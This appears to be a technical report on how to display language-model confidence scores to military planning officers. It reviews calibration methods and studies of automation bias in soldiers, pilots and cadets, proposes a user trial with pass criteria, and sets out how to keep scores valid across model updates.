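The hard part is choosing which cases count as similar. With 25 cases, 80% has a margin of error of 16 points. Including domestic airfields could reduce that margin, but those cases are less similar to the question and would bring back the misleading 90%. The team should fix the groups in advance, by task and data source, because searching for the nearest matches could produce a different, very small group for each question. On a classified system, the display should show only counts, because earlier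 questions may reveal plans the current user has no right to see.

A reliability card is a plainer version that gives one record for each task:

| Task | Answers marked right | Model version and date of test |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment lookups | 90 of 100 | Version A, October |
| Travel-time estimates | 70 of 100 | Version A, October |
| Courses of action | No record: experts disagree on right answers | – |

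A card needs no score from the model, so it suits tools whose scores barely separate right answers from wrong ones. It can stop an officer from assuming that a tool good at lookups is equally good at estimates. But it shows the same figure for every answer within a task.

People use a record when they can see one. In the quiz tournaments of *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering for them, and its recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether they did. Eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have without muting. Most of the muting came too late, after the AI had already lost the team points. A card would have shown teams the AI's record at the start.

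### Withholding the answer

The most drastic option is to show no answer when the score is below a cut-off. The exact values of the scores matter little here, because only their order counts, but the scores must separate right answers from wrong ones well. If the tool in the 100-answer test withholds the 50 answers marked 60%, it removes 20 errors and 30 right answers, and the error rate among the remaining answers falls only from 35% to 30%. With the better score, which splits the answers into groups with 90% and 40% accuracy, withholding the less accurate group removes 30 errors and 20 right answers, and the error rate falls to 10%.

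Withholding answers also imposes the designer's cut-off on everyone. Suppose an error is twice as bad for the officer as having to look up a missing answer. Under the first score, 50 lookups and 15 uncaught errors are as bad as 80 lookups, while the 35 errors from accepting all 100 answers would be as bad as 70. An officer with more at stake might want a stricter cut-off. A label would let each officer choose.

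The argument for showing a blank is that people find it hard to ignore an answer they have seen. In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who could get AI advice rarely declined a question, even though the advice was nearly always wrong. If the AI had withheld those answers, people would have had nothing to copy, but they might still have guessed or asked another tool, so it is uncertain how many would have written "unknown".

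A result from Cohen and colleagues' visual task suggests that a confidence score can be more useful for choosing between the AI's answer and the user's than for showing to the user. They reanalyzed the responses of students who had seen the AI's probabilities, using the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far enough apart and the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.5%. The students had seen the AI's answer before giving their own, so the analysis did not test the effect of withholding it. The rule was also not tested with new participants.

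When a tool withholds an answer, the officer needs to know why. A blank could mean that no information exists, that the tool failed to find it, or that it found an answer with a low score, and the officer should respond differently to each. "Answer withheld because similar answers are often wrong; see the airfield directory" is more useful than an empty field. The tool could also keep the answer behind a button until the officer has recorded a view, so that the answer is still available but the officer forms a judgment before seeing it.

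Deleting doubtful claims from a longer text is riskier. Warren and colleagues cite research in which removing false statements from answers raised users' trust. That trust would be dangerous if the tool removed a true statement, such as a warning about a flooded road, because an officer reading the text would have no sign that anything was missing. The tool should therefore mark where it has deleted a claim.

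### Matching the form to the score and the question

The choice depends first on whether anyone can mark the answers right or wrong. Experts may disagree about a recommended course of action, so for these the tool should show sources, assumptions and reasons, but no score. For other questions, the table gives a starting point, provided the team has tested the score on questions like those its officers ask.

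| What the marked answers show | One fact that the officer can look up | A page with many claims | A forecast of an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score separates right from wrong well, and its level is accurate to about 5 points | Percentage, named as the chance that the answer is right | Percentage beside each important claim | Percentage for the event, with the ICD 203 term |
| The score separates well, but its level is only roughly known | "Check first" on the lower group | Highlighting on the least certain claims | ICD 203 term with its range |
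| The score barely separates right from wrong | Counts for similar earlier questions | A source for each important claim, and the record for the task | Counts for similar earlier forecasts |
| Answers below some score are wrong too often to be useful | Withhold those answers and name a source to consult | Withhold those claims and mark each gap | Withhold the forecast and list the evidence |
| There are too few marked answers to tell | Sources, with no score | Sources, with no score | The evidence for and against, with no probability from the model |

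## Testing the display with military staff

No published experiment seems to have measured how officers or intelligence analysts use a language model's confidence score. But military and aviation researchers have tested simpler aids that display their own reliability, and a few recent studies have given soldiers and cadets AI advice. These results help show which civilian findings are likely to hold for a planning staff, though a team still needs a trial with the people who will use the tool.

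### Simpler aids that reported their reliability

Some armies have developed devices that help soldiers avoid shooting friendly soldiers. A unit on the rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the figure could be an enemy, a civilian or a friendly soldier whose transponder has failed. In *Combat Identification (15au)*, Bryant (2009) summarises three experiments by Wang, Neyedli, Jamieson and Hollands on how people use such a device in simulated combat.

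In one experiment, participants found it hard to estimate how reliable the device was. They relied on it as much as they trusted it, but their trust did not match its accuracy. When the researchers told them its true reliability, they trusted and relied on it appropriately. In another experiment, changing how users activated the device and how it gave feedback affected their trust but generally not their reliance, so a trust questionnaire would have shown a difference that hardly affected behaviour.

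The remaining experiment compared ways of showing the device's reliability. People distinguished friends from enemies better when a graphic faded as reliability fell. They also relied on the device more appropriately when the display combined its reliability with its identification instead of showing them separately. Bryant gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

The project also developed a way to measure over-reliance that a team could use for a language model. It compares a person's willingness to shoot with the best possible willingness, given what the device shows. In signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions, the best value is

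$$\beta_{\text{best}} = \frac{P(\text{friend})}{P(\text{enemy})} \times \frac{\text{cost of shooting a friend}}{\text{cost of sparing an enemy}}$$

and a person's actual value comes from the share of enemies they shoot, $H$, and the share of friends they shoot, $F$:

$$\ln \beta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(F)^2 - z(H)^2\right]$$

Here $z$ converts a share into units of the normal curve, and a lower $\beta$ means the soldier is more ready to shoot. Suppose two thirds of the figures that send no reply are enemies and both mistakes are equally bad, so the best $\beta$ is 0.5. A soldier who shoots 95% of those enemies and 60% of those friends has a $\beta$ of 0.27, and so relies too much on the missing reply. For a planning tool, $H$ would be the share of right answers an officer accepts and $F$ the share of wrong answers the officer accepts.

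The best evidence from experts comes from aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator. An aid detected ice on the aircraft and advised the pilots how to handle it. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its current confidence. The pilots who saw current confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work.

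This result supports showing a score for each answer instead of an overall record, if the score is good enough. But the pilots could soon tell from the aircraft when a response wasn't working, and a planning staff usually lacks such feedback.

Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas at Dallas, directly compared decisions made with and without seeing an AI's uncertainty. For *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, they asked 445 civilians recruited online to classify people from short descriptions, for example by whether a student would pass a class. Participants worked alone, with an AI's prediction, or with both the prediction and its uncertainty. After each of the 40 cases, they learned whether they had been right.

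Seeing the AI's prediction raised people's accuracy a lot, and also seeing its uncertainty raised it a little more, though the second improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Seven of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty did better than the AI, compared with two of the 150 who saw only its prediction. In a second experiment with 600 people, accuracy did not differ significantly between needle and dot displays, or between displays that showed one value and those that showed a range.

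The experiment by Marusich and colleagues is close to the best case for a score, because they used the known right answers to make sure the scores were good before anyone saw them. They write that the method would be "reckless and naive" without those answers. A planning tool's score will be worse, so its benefit could easily be too small to notice.

### Soldiers, cadets and AI advice

A more recent experiment with soldiers shows that a display can change one kind of mistake without changing the overall error rate much. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024), 36 active-duty soldiers in virtual reality used camouflage patterns to decide whether an approaching figure was a friend or an enemy. The analysis covered 29 of them. A box always marked the figure. In some blocks of trials, a bar or a row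 of ten dots above the box also showed the estimated chance that the figure was an enemy.

The displays had little effect on errors overall. But when a figure with a clear pattern started far away, 18% of "enemy" decisions were wrong with the box alone, compared with 39% with the bar and 33% with the dots. The soldiers were normally more careful about calling someone an enemy than a friend, but they lost that caution for these figures when they saw the bar or dots. The simulated estimate became more accurate as the figure approached, so the soldiers seem to have relied on it most when it was least accurate.

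The estimates are uncertain, with plausible ranges of 6% to 34% for the box and 20% to 47% for the dots. The published range for the bar is evidently a misprint, because it excludes the bar's own estimate. Even so, the overall error rate alone would not have shown a possible rise in the most serious mistake.

Research on military map displays supports keeping uncertainty visible at all times. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness* (2025) compared two ways of showing a system's confidence in a target's identity. Users understood the situation better with a permanent label than with a dot they had to hover over, though the sample was small.

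*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) comes closest to testing displayed confidence with future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identified aircraft as friendly or hostile under time limits of 7 or 10 seconds. They then received advice from what they believed was an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experiment described the adviser as extensively tested and trained for half of the advice, and as still in testing and training for the other half.

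Cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time with a well-tested adviser and 4.6% of the time with one still in testing. In a comparison group of 702 civilians of similar age and education, the description made almost no difference (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person hardly affected the cadets. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets match their trust to the evidence for a system. (A summary table in the paper gives switching rates about twice as high for both groups, so the comparison is safer than the exact levels.)

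This is encouraging for a display of past performance, because the description concerned the adviser's testing rather than the particular answer. But the experiment randomised whether the advice was right, so the description didn't help cadets tell good advice from bad. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against the civilians' 52%, and had less reason to change their answers. And the civilians took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

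Serving personnel may trust AI too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments with a replica of an AI system the military uses for targeting. According to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 Israeli participants tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike could cause high collateral damage. Explanations reduced this distrust and led to more thoughtful evaluations. Whether the reduced distrust is an improvement depends on how often the recommendations were right. Kahn and colleagues give a historical example of harm from distrust. By their account, the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

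### Which civilian results carry over

A score has the same limits for military staff as for other users, because those limits come from the model. A score with an AUC of 0.6 on questions about foreign airfields has that AUC whether a student or a colonel reads it. A tool's long, fluent explanations probably also raise officers' confidence, since doctors followed wrong advice too. How much a score changes what officers do is harder to predict.

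Training can help or hurt, since an officer who knows the subject should catch more errors but also loses more by following a score that is too high. West Point cadets responded to information about testing, while civilians ignored it. This suggests that trained staff may make better use of a record of past performance than the civilian experiments imply.

The effect of accountability on how people use decision aids is mostly untested. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* sets out to test the hypothesis that people who must answer for their decisions will follow faulty aids less, using 52 students in simulated combat. Accountability could also plausibly make people follow faulty aids more, because an officer who relies on an answer marked 90% can cite that score in their defence if the answer is wrong.

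Most participants in the civilian experiments worked alone, and few had to consider rank. On a military staff, a captain's answer goes into a brief that a colonel reads. The captain may hesitate to overrule a high confidence score that the colonel can also see, and the colonel may assume that the captain has checked it.

Military tasks differ most in time pressure. Gardony and colleagues added points and other game elements to make soldiers decide faster, and the average response took 3.3 seconds, compared with 15.7 in their earlier study. Three seconds is too short to look anything up, so a display for such decisions mainly changes which answer people accept. A planner with an hour can check details such as a runway length, and a score is then most useful for deciding which details to check.

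### Official requirements and tools in service

International statements on military AI call for protection against over-reliance but do not prescribe a display. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* by October 2024. Under its training provision, as Kahn and colleagues quote it, states should ensure that people who use or approve military AI understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to judge when to use it and to reduce the risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much. A May 2025 draft by the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias, but it concerns weapons and may not cover a planning tool.

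A confidence score could serve both aims, but only measuring what users do with the model's right and wrong answers can show whether over-reliance has fallen. In US intelligence work, the *Analytic Standards* govern how a finished product expresses likelihood and confidence, so a trial should look at what analysts write in their reports as well as what they click.

Public accounts of military tools in use are a poor guide to how those tools present uncertainty. Kahn and colleagues describe the US military's Maven Smart System mainly in terms of speed and staffing. Twenty people using it could match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war. They also argue that the Israeli military's use of Lavender, a system that generates targeting recommendations, reflected confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, commanders had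 decided how much uncertainty to tolerate before an operator saw a recommendation.

Defense One (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, said in March that military users might come to depend too much on a single untrustworthy tool. Anyone approving a tool should ask to see the actual screen, a list of the answers that carry a score, and the results of any user tests.

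### Setting up a trial

The trial should randomly assign officers who do the relevant job to one of four groups. All four groups see the same questions and the same answers from the tool, and only the information beside each answer differs. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* describes a similar 2025 experiment with civilians, which compared people who saw a model's answer, people who saw its answer and stated confidence, and people who could revise their own answers without help.

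Suppose each officer gets 40 questions. The tool gives its stronger score to 30 answers, of which 24 are right, and its weaker score to 10, of which 4 are right.

| Group | Beside the 30 stronger answers | Beside the 10 weaker answers |
|---|---|---|
| No score | Nothing | Nothing |
| Raw score | 95% | 70% |
| Corrected score | 80% | 40% |
| Past performance | "70 of 100 similar answers were right" | The same |

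Comparing the corrected score with no score shows whether the display is worth having. The difference between the raw and corrected groups measures the benefit of recalibration, and the last group shows whether a plain record would do as well. The team should choose the main comparison beforehand, because four groups make six possible pairs, and one may look significant by chance.

The 12 wrong answers, which are the planted errors, should be real mistakes taken from the tool's logs. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) controlled exactly what 77 participants saw by writing plausible errors into a model's answers. But an invented error has no genuine confidence score, so in a trial of confidence scores the researcher would have to make one up.

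The planted errors must also leave the corrected score calibrated. If the team adds six wrong answers to the 30 in the stronger group to get more data, only 24 of 36 (67%) are right, and the displayed 80% is too high. The trial would then test a miscalibrated score labeled as corrected. The team has to add enough right answers along with the extra errors to keep accuracy at 80% in the stronger group and 40% in the weaker one.

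The overall error rate in the trial also matters. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If the real tool is wrong 5% of the time and the trial version 30% of the time, officers will probably be more alert in the trial than at work. A trial with a lower error rate would be more realistic but would need far more questions, since 40 questions at 5% contain only two errors.

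Officers should see the tool's answer when they would in daily use. Asking for their own answer first makes it easy to tell who changed their mind, but it also makes them think before they see the tool's answer, which they may never do at work. Feedback should also match real conditions, so an analyst who would not learn the outcome for months at work should get no feedback during the trial. A short check before the trial can show whether officers understand that "80%" means the chance that the answer is right.

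### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Agreement with right answers | Share of the tool's right answers that officers keep |
| Error recovery | Share of the tool's wrong answers that officers replace with the right one, separately for stronger and weaker scores |
| Checking | Share of answers that officers look up, and share of those lookups that concern wrong answers |
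| Time | Median time per question, including lookups |
| Human confidence | Officer's estimate of the chance that the tool's answer is right |

Researchers can't tell from final accuracy alone why a display worked. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how people handle false answers from AI. They recommend measuring scepticism, checking and reliance separately, since a person can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and still miss the error. Most of the studies they reviewed measured reliance and inferred scepticism and checking.

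The software can directly record when staff check an answer. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, participants looked for troop movements with a simulated system. They could click "review" to see three pieces of satellite data and a statement of the system's confidence in its verdict, and each click recorded a decision to look further. A planning trial could put an airfield directory behind a similar button.

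Limiting the number of lookups makes the measure more informative. *U-Lens* (2026), an experiment on displays of uncertainty in long answers, required each participant to spend exactly five "verification credits" before submitting. Suppose officers in the planning trial get ten lookups for 40 answers. Random lookups would find three of the 12 errors on average, while lookups spent on the weaker answers would find six. The difference measures how well the display guides checking, even if officers don't always correct the errors they find.

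Logs can also show when apparent caution doesn't stop someone from accepting a false answer. Liu and colleagues found that some people who relied too much on the model had hesitated and asked it follow-up questions but still accepted its false answer, so asking the same tool again shouldn't count as a check. The team should test the logging before the trial. In Gardony and colleagues' experiment, a coding error delayed some responses by about a second and made the timing data too hard to interpret.

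### Fixing the pass mark

Before testing begins, the team should write down what result would justify the display. It might require that final accuracy be higher than with no score, and that neither agreement with right answers nor recovery from confident errors (wrong answers with the stronger score) fall by more than 5 points. Marusich and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, so readers could see that the second experiment did not support them.

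A limit of 5 points is hard to verify. Answers from the same officer tend to resemble each other, so six errors from one person are worth less than six from different people. If each officer sees $k$ errors and the correlation between one officer's results is $\rho$, the number of observations shrinks by a factor of

$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

With 60 officers in each group and six confident errors per officer, each group provides 360 observations. If results from the same officer have a correlation of 0.1, those 360 are equivalent to 240 independent observations. If recovery is around 40% in both groups, the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points. The team would need about 185 officers per group to reduce it to 5 points. Even then, a display that left recovery unchanged would pass only about half the time.

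Few units can spare so many people. A team with 240 officers could run two groups of 120 instead of four of 60, which would reduce the margin to about 6 points but leave the raw score and past performance untested. It could also accept that a small trial will detect serious harm but can't rule out moderate harm. The plan should therefore allow a third verdict besides pass and fail, for results whose margin of error includes the limit.

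### A higher average with more confident errors

Suppose the trial runs with 60 officers per group and produces these invented results:

| Outcome | No score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers kept (of 1,680) | 1,428 (85%) | 1,512 (90%) |
| Errors with the weaker score recovered (of 360) | 144 (40%) | 216 (60%) |
| Errors with the stronger score recovered (of 360) | 144 (40%) | 90 (25%) |
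| All errors recovered (of 720) | 288 (40%) | 306 (42.5%) |
| Final accuracy (of 2,400) | 71.5% | 75.8% |

The display raises accuracy by more than 4 points and slightly improves overall error recovery. But recovery from confident errors falls by 15 points, with a margin of error of about 8, so the true fall is probably between 7 and 23 points. The display fails because that whole range is above the 5-point limit.

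The officers may not have done anything wrong. Answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time, and by the cost rule for checking, an officer should accept them if an error costs less than five times as much as a lookup. The score leads officers to check lower-scoring answers more, which produces most of the extra corrections, and higher-scoring answers less, although these contain half the errors. Recalibration can't fix this, because the right and wrong answers in the higher-scoring group have the same score.

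The display leaves 54 more confident errors in the final answers but 156 fewer errors of other kinds. Leaving aside the effort of lookups, it does more good than harm unless a confident error is more than about 2.9 times as harmful as another error. For routine supply questions, the two kinds of error are probably similarly harmful. For a runway length in an operation order, a confident error could well be worse, because later readers also see the high score and are less likely to question the figure.

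Letting the higher average outweigh the failed limit would defeat the purpose of fixing the limit beforehand. The results suggest changes to the display, such as requiring a lookup for certain critical facts whatever their score, or marking the weaker answers "check first" and showing no percentage on the others. Either change would create a new display, which the team should test on officers who did not take part in the first trial.

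## Keeping the score valid when the model is updated

A user trial tests a tool with one model, one prompt, one collection of documents and one mix of questions. Any of these can change later, for example when the supplier releases a new model, the team rewrites the prompt, or staff start asking about a different theatre. A displayed 80% may then no longer mean that about 80% of such answers are right, even though the screen looks the same.

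The meaning of a confidence score can change even if the tool doesn't. For example, answers marked 80% are right 90% of the time for equipment lookups and 70% of the time for travel-time estimates, so the label is accurate overall only while staff ask equal numbers of each. If four in five questions during an exercise ask for travel-time estimates, answers marked 80% are right only 74% of the time.

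Small changes to a prompt can affect accuracy as well as the score. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to their writers' ages. Telling the models that the texts came from a college biology final significantly lowered the best model's accuracy. Adding a sentence about how writers adapt to their readers raised another model's accuracy by 21 points.

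New documents can differ in form from those in the test set. In Khan and Misri's test with capital letters, the average ECE of a fine-tuned version of their model also rose from 0.056 to 0.202, and a correction fitted on normal text reduced it only to 0.160. A larger document store can make the relevant passage harder to find. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models from six laboratories, the models got 167 questions wrong when the evidence was buried and stated at least 80% confidence on 120 of them.

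Longer conversations can also affect confidence and calibration. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked stated confidence over five turns. Confidence fell significantly for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and hardly changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and calibration error rose significantly for two of the three models tested. A score tested on single questions may therefore need retesting once staff start having long conversations with the tool.

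### Changes in scores and changes in accuracy

To find out what an update has changed, a team can run the old and new versions on the same marked questions. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, so

$$\text{change in overconfidence} = \text{change in average confidence} - \text{change in accuracy}$$

Suppose the old version's confidence averaged 80% and 80% of its answers were right. The table shows four possible replacements.

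| New version | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answers, higher scores | 90% | 80% | +10 points |
| Same scores, more errors | 80% | 70% | +10 points |
| Same scores, fewer errors | 80% | 90% | −10 points |
| Higher scores, fewer errors | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The ECE would be at least 0.10 in each of the first three cases, but the team should respond to them differently. If only the scores have risen, a new correction solves the problem. If accuracy has fallen, a new correction makes the label correct again, but the team should first ask why it is replacing a better model with a worse one. If accuracy has risen and the scores have not, officers will waste time checking good answers.

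### Successive versions of commercial models

Few published tests measure confidence across successive versions of the same commercial model. *ConfidenceBench* is the most useful because it gave three versions each of Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet the same 200 private multiple-choice questions and the same request for a probability. Each model answered the full set three times.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
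|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 |

Accuracy and calibration can change separately when a model is updated, so a team can't tell from accuracy alone whether an update affects its confidence display. Accuracy rose by 7 points from Opus 4.1 to 4.5, but the ECE did not improve. The ECE then fell by half from Opus 4.5 to 4.6, while accuracy barely changed. A correction fitted to Opus 4.5 would probably be wrong for Opus 4.6, which was underconfident on all four kinds of question in the test. If the correction lowered the scores, it would make that underconfidence worse.

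The questions are unusual because a quarter of them are about things a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The size of each change could be quite different for questions about runway lengths.

Lee's test covers a longer interval. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol, average stated confidence fell from 86% to 64%, while accuracy rose from 25% to 63%. Overconfidence dropped from about 60 points to 1, and roughly two thirds of that drop came from better answers. But the test used only three texts, and for five of the six models, including some of the newest, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher on wrong answers. The good match for GPT-5.6 Sol may not extend to other tasks, since that model was also in the audit with buried evidence, where models routinely stated 90 to 100% confidence and were right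 far less often.

### Fine-tuning

A military team may fine-tune a model itself, which means training it further on the team's own examples. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested how fine-tuning affects 12 confidence scores based on token probabilities or on differences between repeated outputs. The test covered 216 combinations of these scores with six open models and three tasks (translation, questions about a text, and school mathematics).

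The paper calls its measure calibration, but it is closer to discrimination. The researchers discard outputs one by one, starting with the lowest score, and track the average quality of those that remain. If $A$ is the area under the resulting curve, the prediction-rejection ratio is

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

A value of 1 means the score ranks the outputs in the ideal order, and 0 means it ranks them no better than chance.

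After fine-tuning, the ratio was worse in 112 combinations, 43 of them significantly, and better in 104, 47 of them significantly. The researchers could not predict from the model's behaviour beforehand whether the ratio would improve or worsen. A fall in this ratio is more serious than a fall in calibration, because refitting the correction can't reverse it.

The comparison probably exaggerates the risk of routine retraining. Before fine-tuning, some models were not really attempting the task, so their scores may have meant little. When the researchers instead compared models after one pass through the training examples with the same models at the end of training, 110 combinations got worse, but only two significantly.

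The likely cause is that fine-tuning raised token probabilities on most outputs, whether or not the outputs had improved. In one example, a model correctly answered that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a score of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it gave the wrong answer with a score of 0.70. On some datasets, scores were also slightly higher for questions that resembled the training examples. A model trained on doctrine manuals might therefore give a wrong answer a high score because the answer resembles doctrine.

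### Matching the remedy to the change

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had the old and new versions of three open models grade the same research proposals with the same instructions. Each update caused a different problem. The scores were grades for quality, not probabilities, but the same kinds of change can affect a confidence score.

Qwen 3.6 gave grades about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5 did, and much of the proposals' ranking stayed the same. Gemma 4 gave lower grades than Gemma 3 to weak proposals and higher grades to strong ones, so no single adjustment could turn the old grades into the new ones. Mistral Small 3.2 gave the same grade to 93% of 300 proposals, although it wrote specific comments on each.

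| What the update changed | Remedy for grades | Equivalent for a confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| General level of the scores | Recalibrate | Refit the correction |
| Order of the scores | Grade everything again, or keep the old version | Measure the AUC again; choose another score or keep the old version if it has fallen |
| Nearly all scores are now the same | Don't use the new version | Hide the score |

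Zhang and Yang propose a check that takes about 200 model calls to tell these cases apart before a new version goes live. They set its thresholds after seeing part of their data, then tried it on the update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. On 48 test proposals, the new version was 0.45 standard deviations stricter, and the check's result was to recalibrate. On a larger set, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations, and the two versions gave different pass-or-fail results for 33% of proposals. Recalibration reduced this to 19%.

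The Mistral result also depended on the prompt and the task. Rewording the instructions restored some of the variation in the new version's grades but made no difference to the old version's. On computer code, the new version's grades did not collapse. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) similarly found that a prompt designed to improve confidence scores somewhat reduced the accuracy of older commercial models but mostly not that of newer ones. Testing a prompt on the old version, and the new version with a different prompt, therefore doesn't show that the new version will work with the first prompt.

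A newer release isn't necessarily better. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) tested whether respondents simulated by Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 showed the same positive or negative relationship between two questionnaires as real people did. The two older releases each got 13 of 14 relationships right (92.9%), and the newest got 10 (71.4%). With only 14 relationships, the difference could be due to chance. The paper also uses "calibration" to mean agreement with human survey answers, so its results are not direct evidence about the accuracy of confidence scores.

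### Users who have learned what the old score meant

An update also affects people who have learned when to trust the tool. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a score that people have learned to use suddenly misleads them. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and confidence score. Because the questions had no real answers, participants could rely only on the score to judge whether the AI was right. They bet up to 10 cents on each judgment and immediately learned the outcome.

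The 39 people in the control group saw 60 items with what the paper calls calibrated confidence. The AI was right about 70% of the time. Every answer above 55% confidence was right and every answer below 45% was wrong, which made the score easy to learn but not calibrated in the usual sense. Another 30 people saw 10 items of this kind, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more items like the first 10.

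The five confidently wrong answers had a lasting effect. Bets in this group averaged 5 cents and 78% of judgments were correct, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the control group. Other groups saw between one and nine confidently wrong answers.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet after item 40 | Correct judgments after item 40 | Winnings from item 19 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% | 207 cents |
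| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% | 188 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% | 193 cents |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% | 158 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% | 147 cents |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% | 118 cents |

People who had seen five errors were again judging nearly as well as the control group more than 25 normal items later, but they still bet about 1.5 cents less. They could read the score correctly but were unwilling to rely on it. Staff officers might similarly keep checking every answer long after the team has repaired a faulty update.

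Distrust also spread to other subjects. When the confidently wrong answers were all about mathematics or all about trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. Right answers with low confidence did less harm but still cut winnings to 4.2 cents per item, compared with 5.2 in the control group and 4.0 after the confidently wrong answers. The ECE over the full 60 items was almost the same in every group, so an average for the whole period would not have revealed the episode.

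The participants were paid online workers, and the experiment averaged about seven minutes. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken such reactions. The fault in their experiment also ended after five items, while a faulty update lasts until someone notices it.

An update that makes an AI more accurate can still make its users' decisions worse. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that a team's performance can fall if the new version makes new mistakes on cases where people had learned to trust the AI. The paper describes a trade-off between an AI's performance and its compatibility with what users expect.

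Suppose an old version answers 50 questions about domestic airfields, all correctly, and 50 about foreign ones, of which 30 are right. Officers learn to accept the domestic answers and look up the foreign ones, so no errors remain. A new version gets 40 domestic and 45 foreign answers right. Its accuracy has risen from 80% to 85%, but officers who keep their habits now accept ten wrong domestic answers. A simple measure of compatibility is

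$$\text{compatibility} = \frac{\text{questions both versions answer correctly}}{\text{questions the old version answers correctly}}$$

If the new version keeps all 30 of the old correct foreign answers, this is 70/80, or 87.5%. The team should warn users about the domestic airfields, because users couldn't see the problem from the overall accuracy or from an accurate overall score.

Correcting an overconfident score can also lead users to reject good answers. In Li and Steyvers' experiment with moving dots, people learned to discount such scores. If users are not told about the correction, those who learned to discount the old score may keep discounting the new one.

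It is therefore better to keep the meaning of the displayed number fixed and refit the calculation behind it for each release. Berlin (2026) does this for security software that raises alerts in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*. A threshold of 0.5 on the displayed score always flags one harmless item in 1,000, whichever version of the detector is running. In a test on card payments, the actual false-alarm rate was within 2.3% of the target for rates between 10% and 0.1%. The test used one detector, not a series of releases. Berlin also points out that a detector could meet its false-alarm target while catching hardly any fraud. Similarly, a language model's 80% confidence score can stay accurate after an update while the AUC falls, so the team has to check both calibration and AUC.

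### The check before release

A team can handle each update with the same procedure:

1. Fix the exact model version, prompt, settings and document store, and record them with every answer.
2. Keep a private set of marked questions drawn from real use.
3. Run the old and new versions on that set, each at least twice.
4. Refit the correction on some of the new answers and test it on the rest.
5. Release the new version without a score, or keep the old version, until the score passes for each task type.
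6. Mark a random sample of answers in use, and hide the score again if its accuracy falls.

Running each version twice shows how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. Zhang and Yang did this and found that the order of the grades differed noticeably between two runs of the same version. A difference between versions counts as drift only if it is larger than the difference between runs of the same version.

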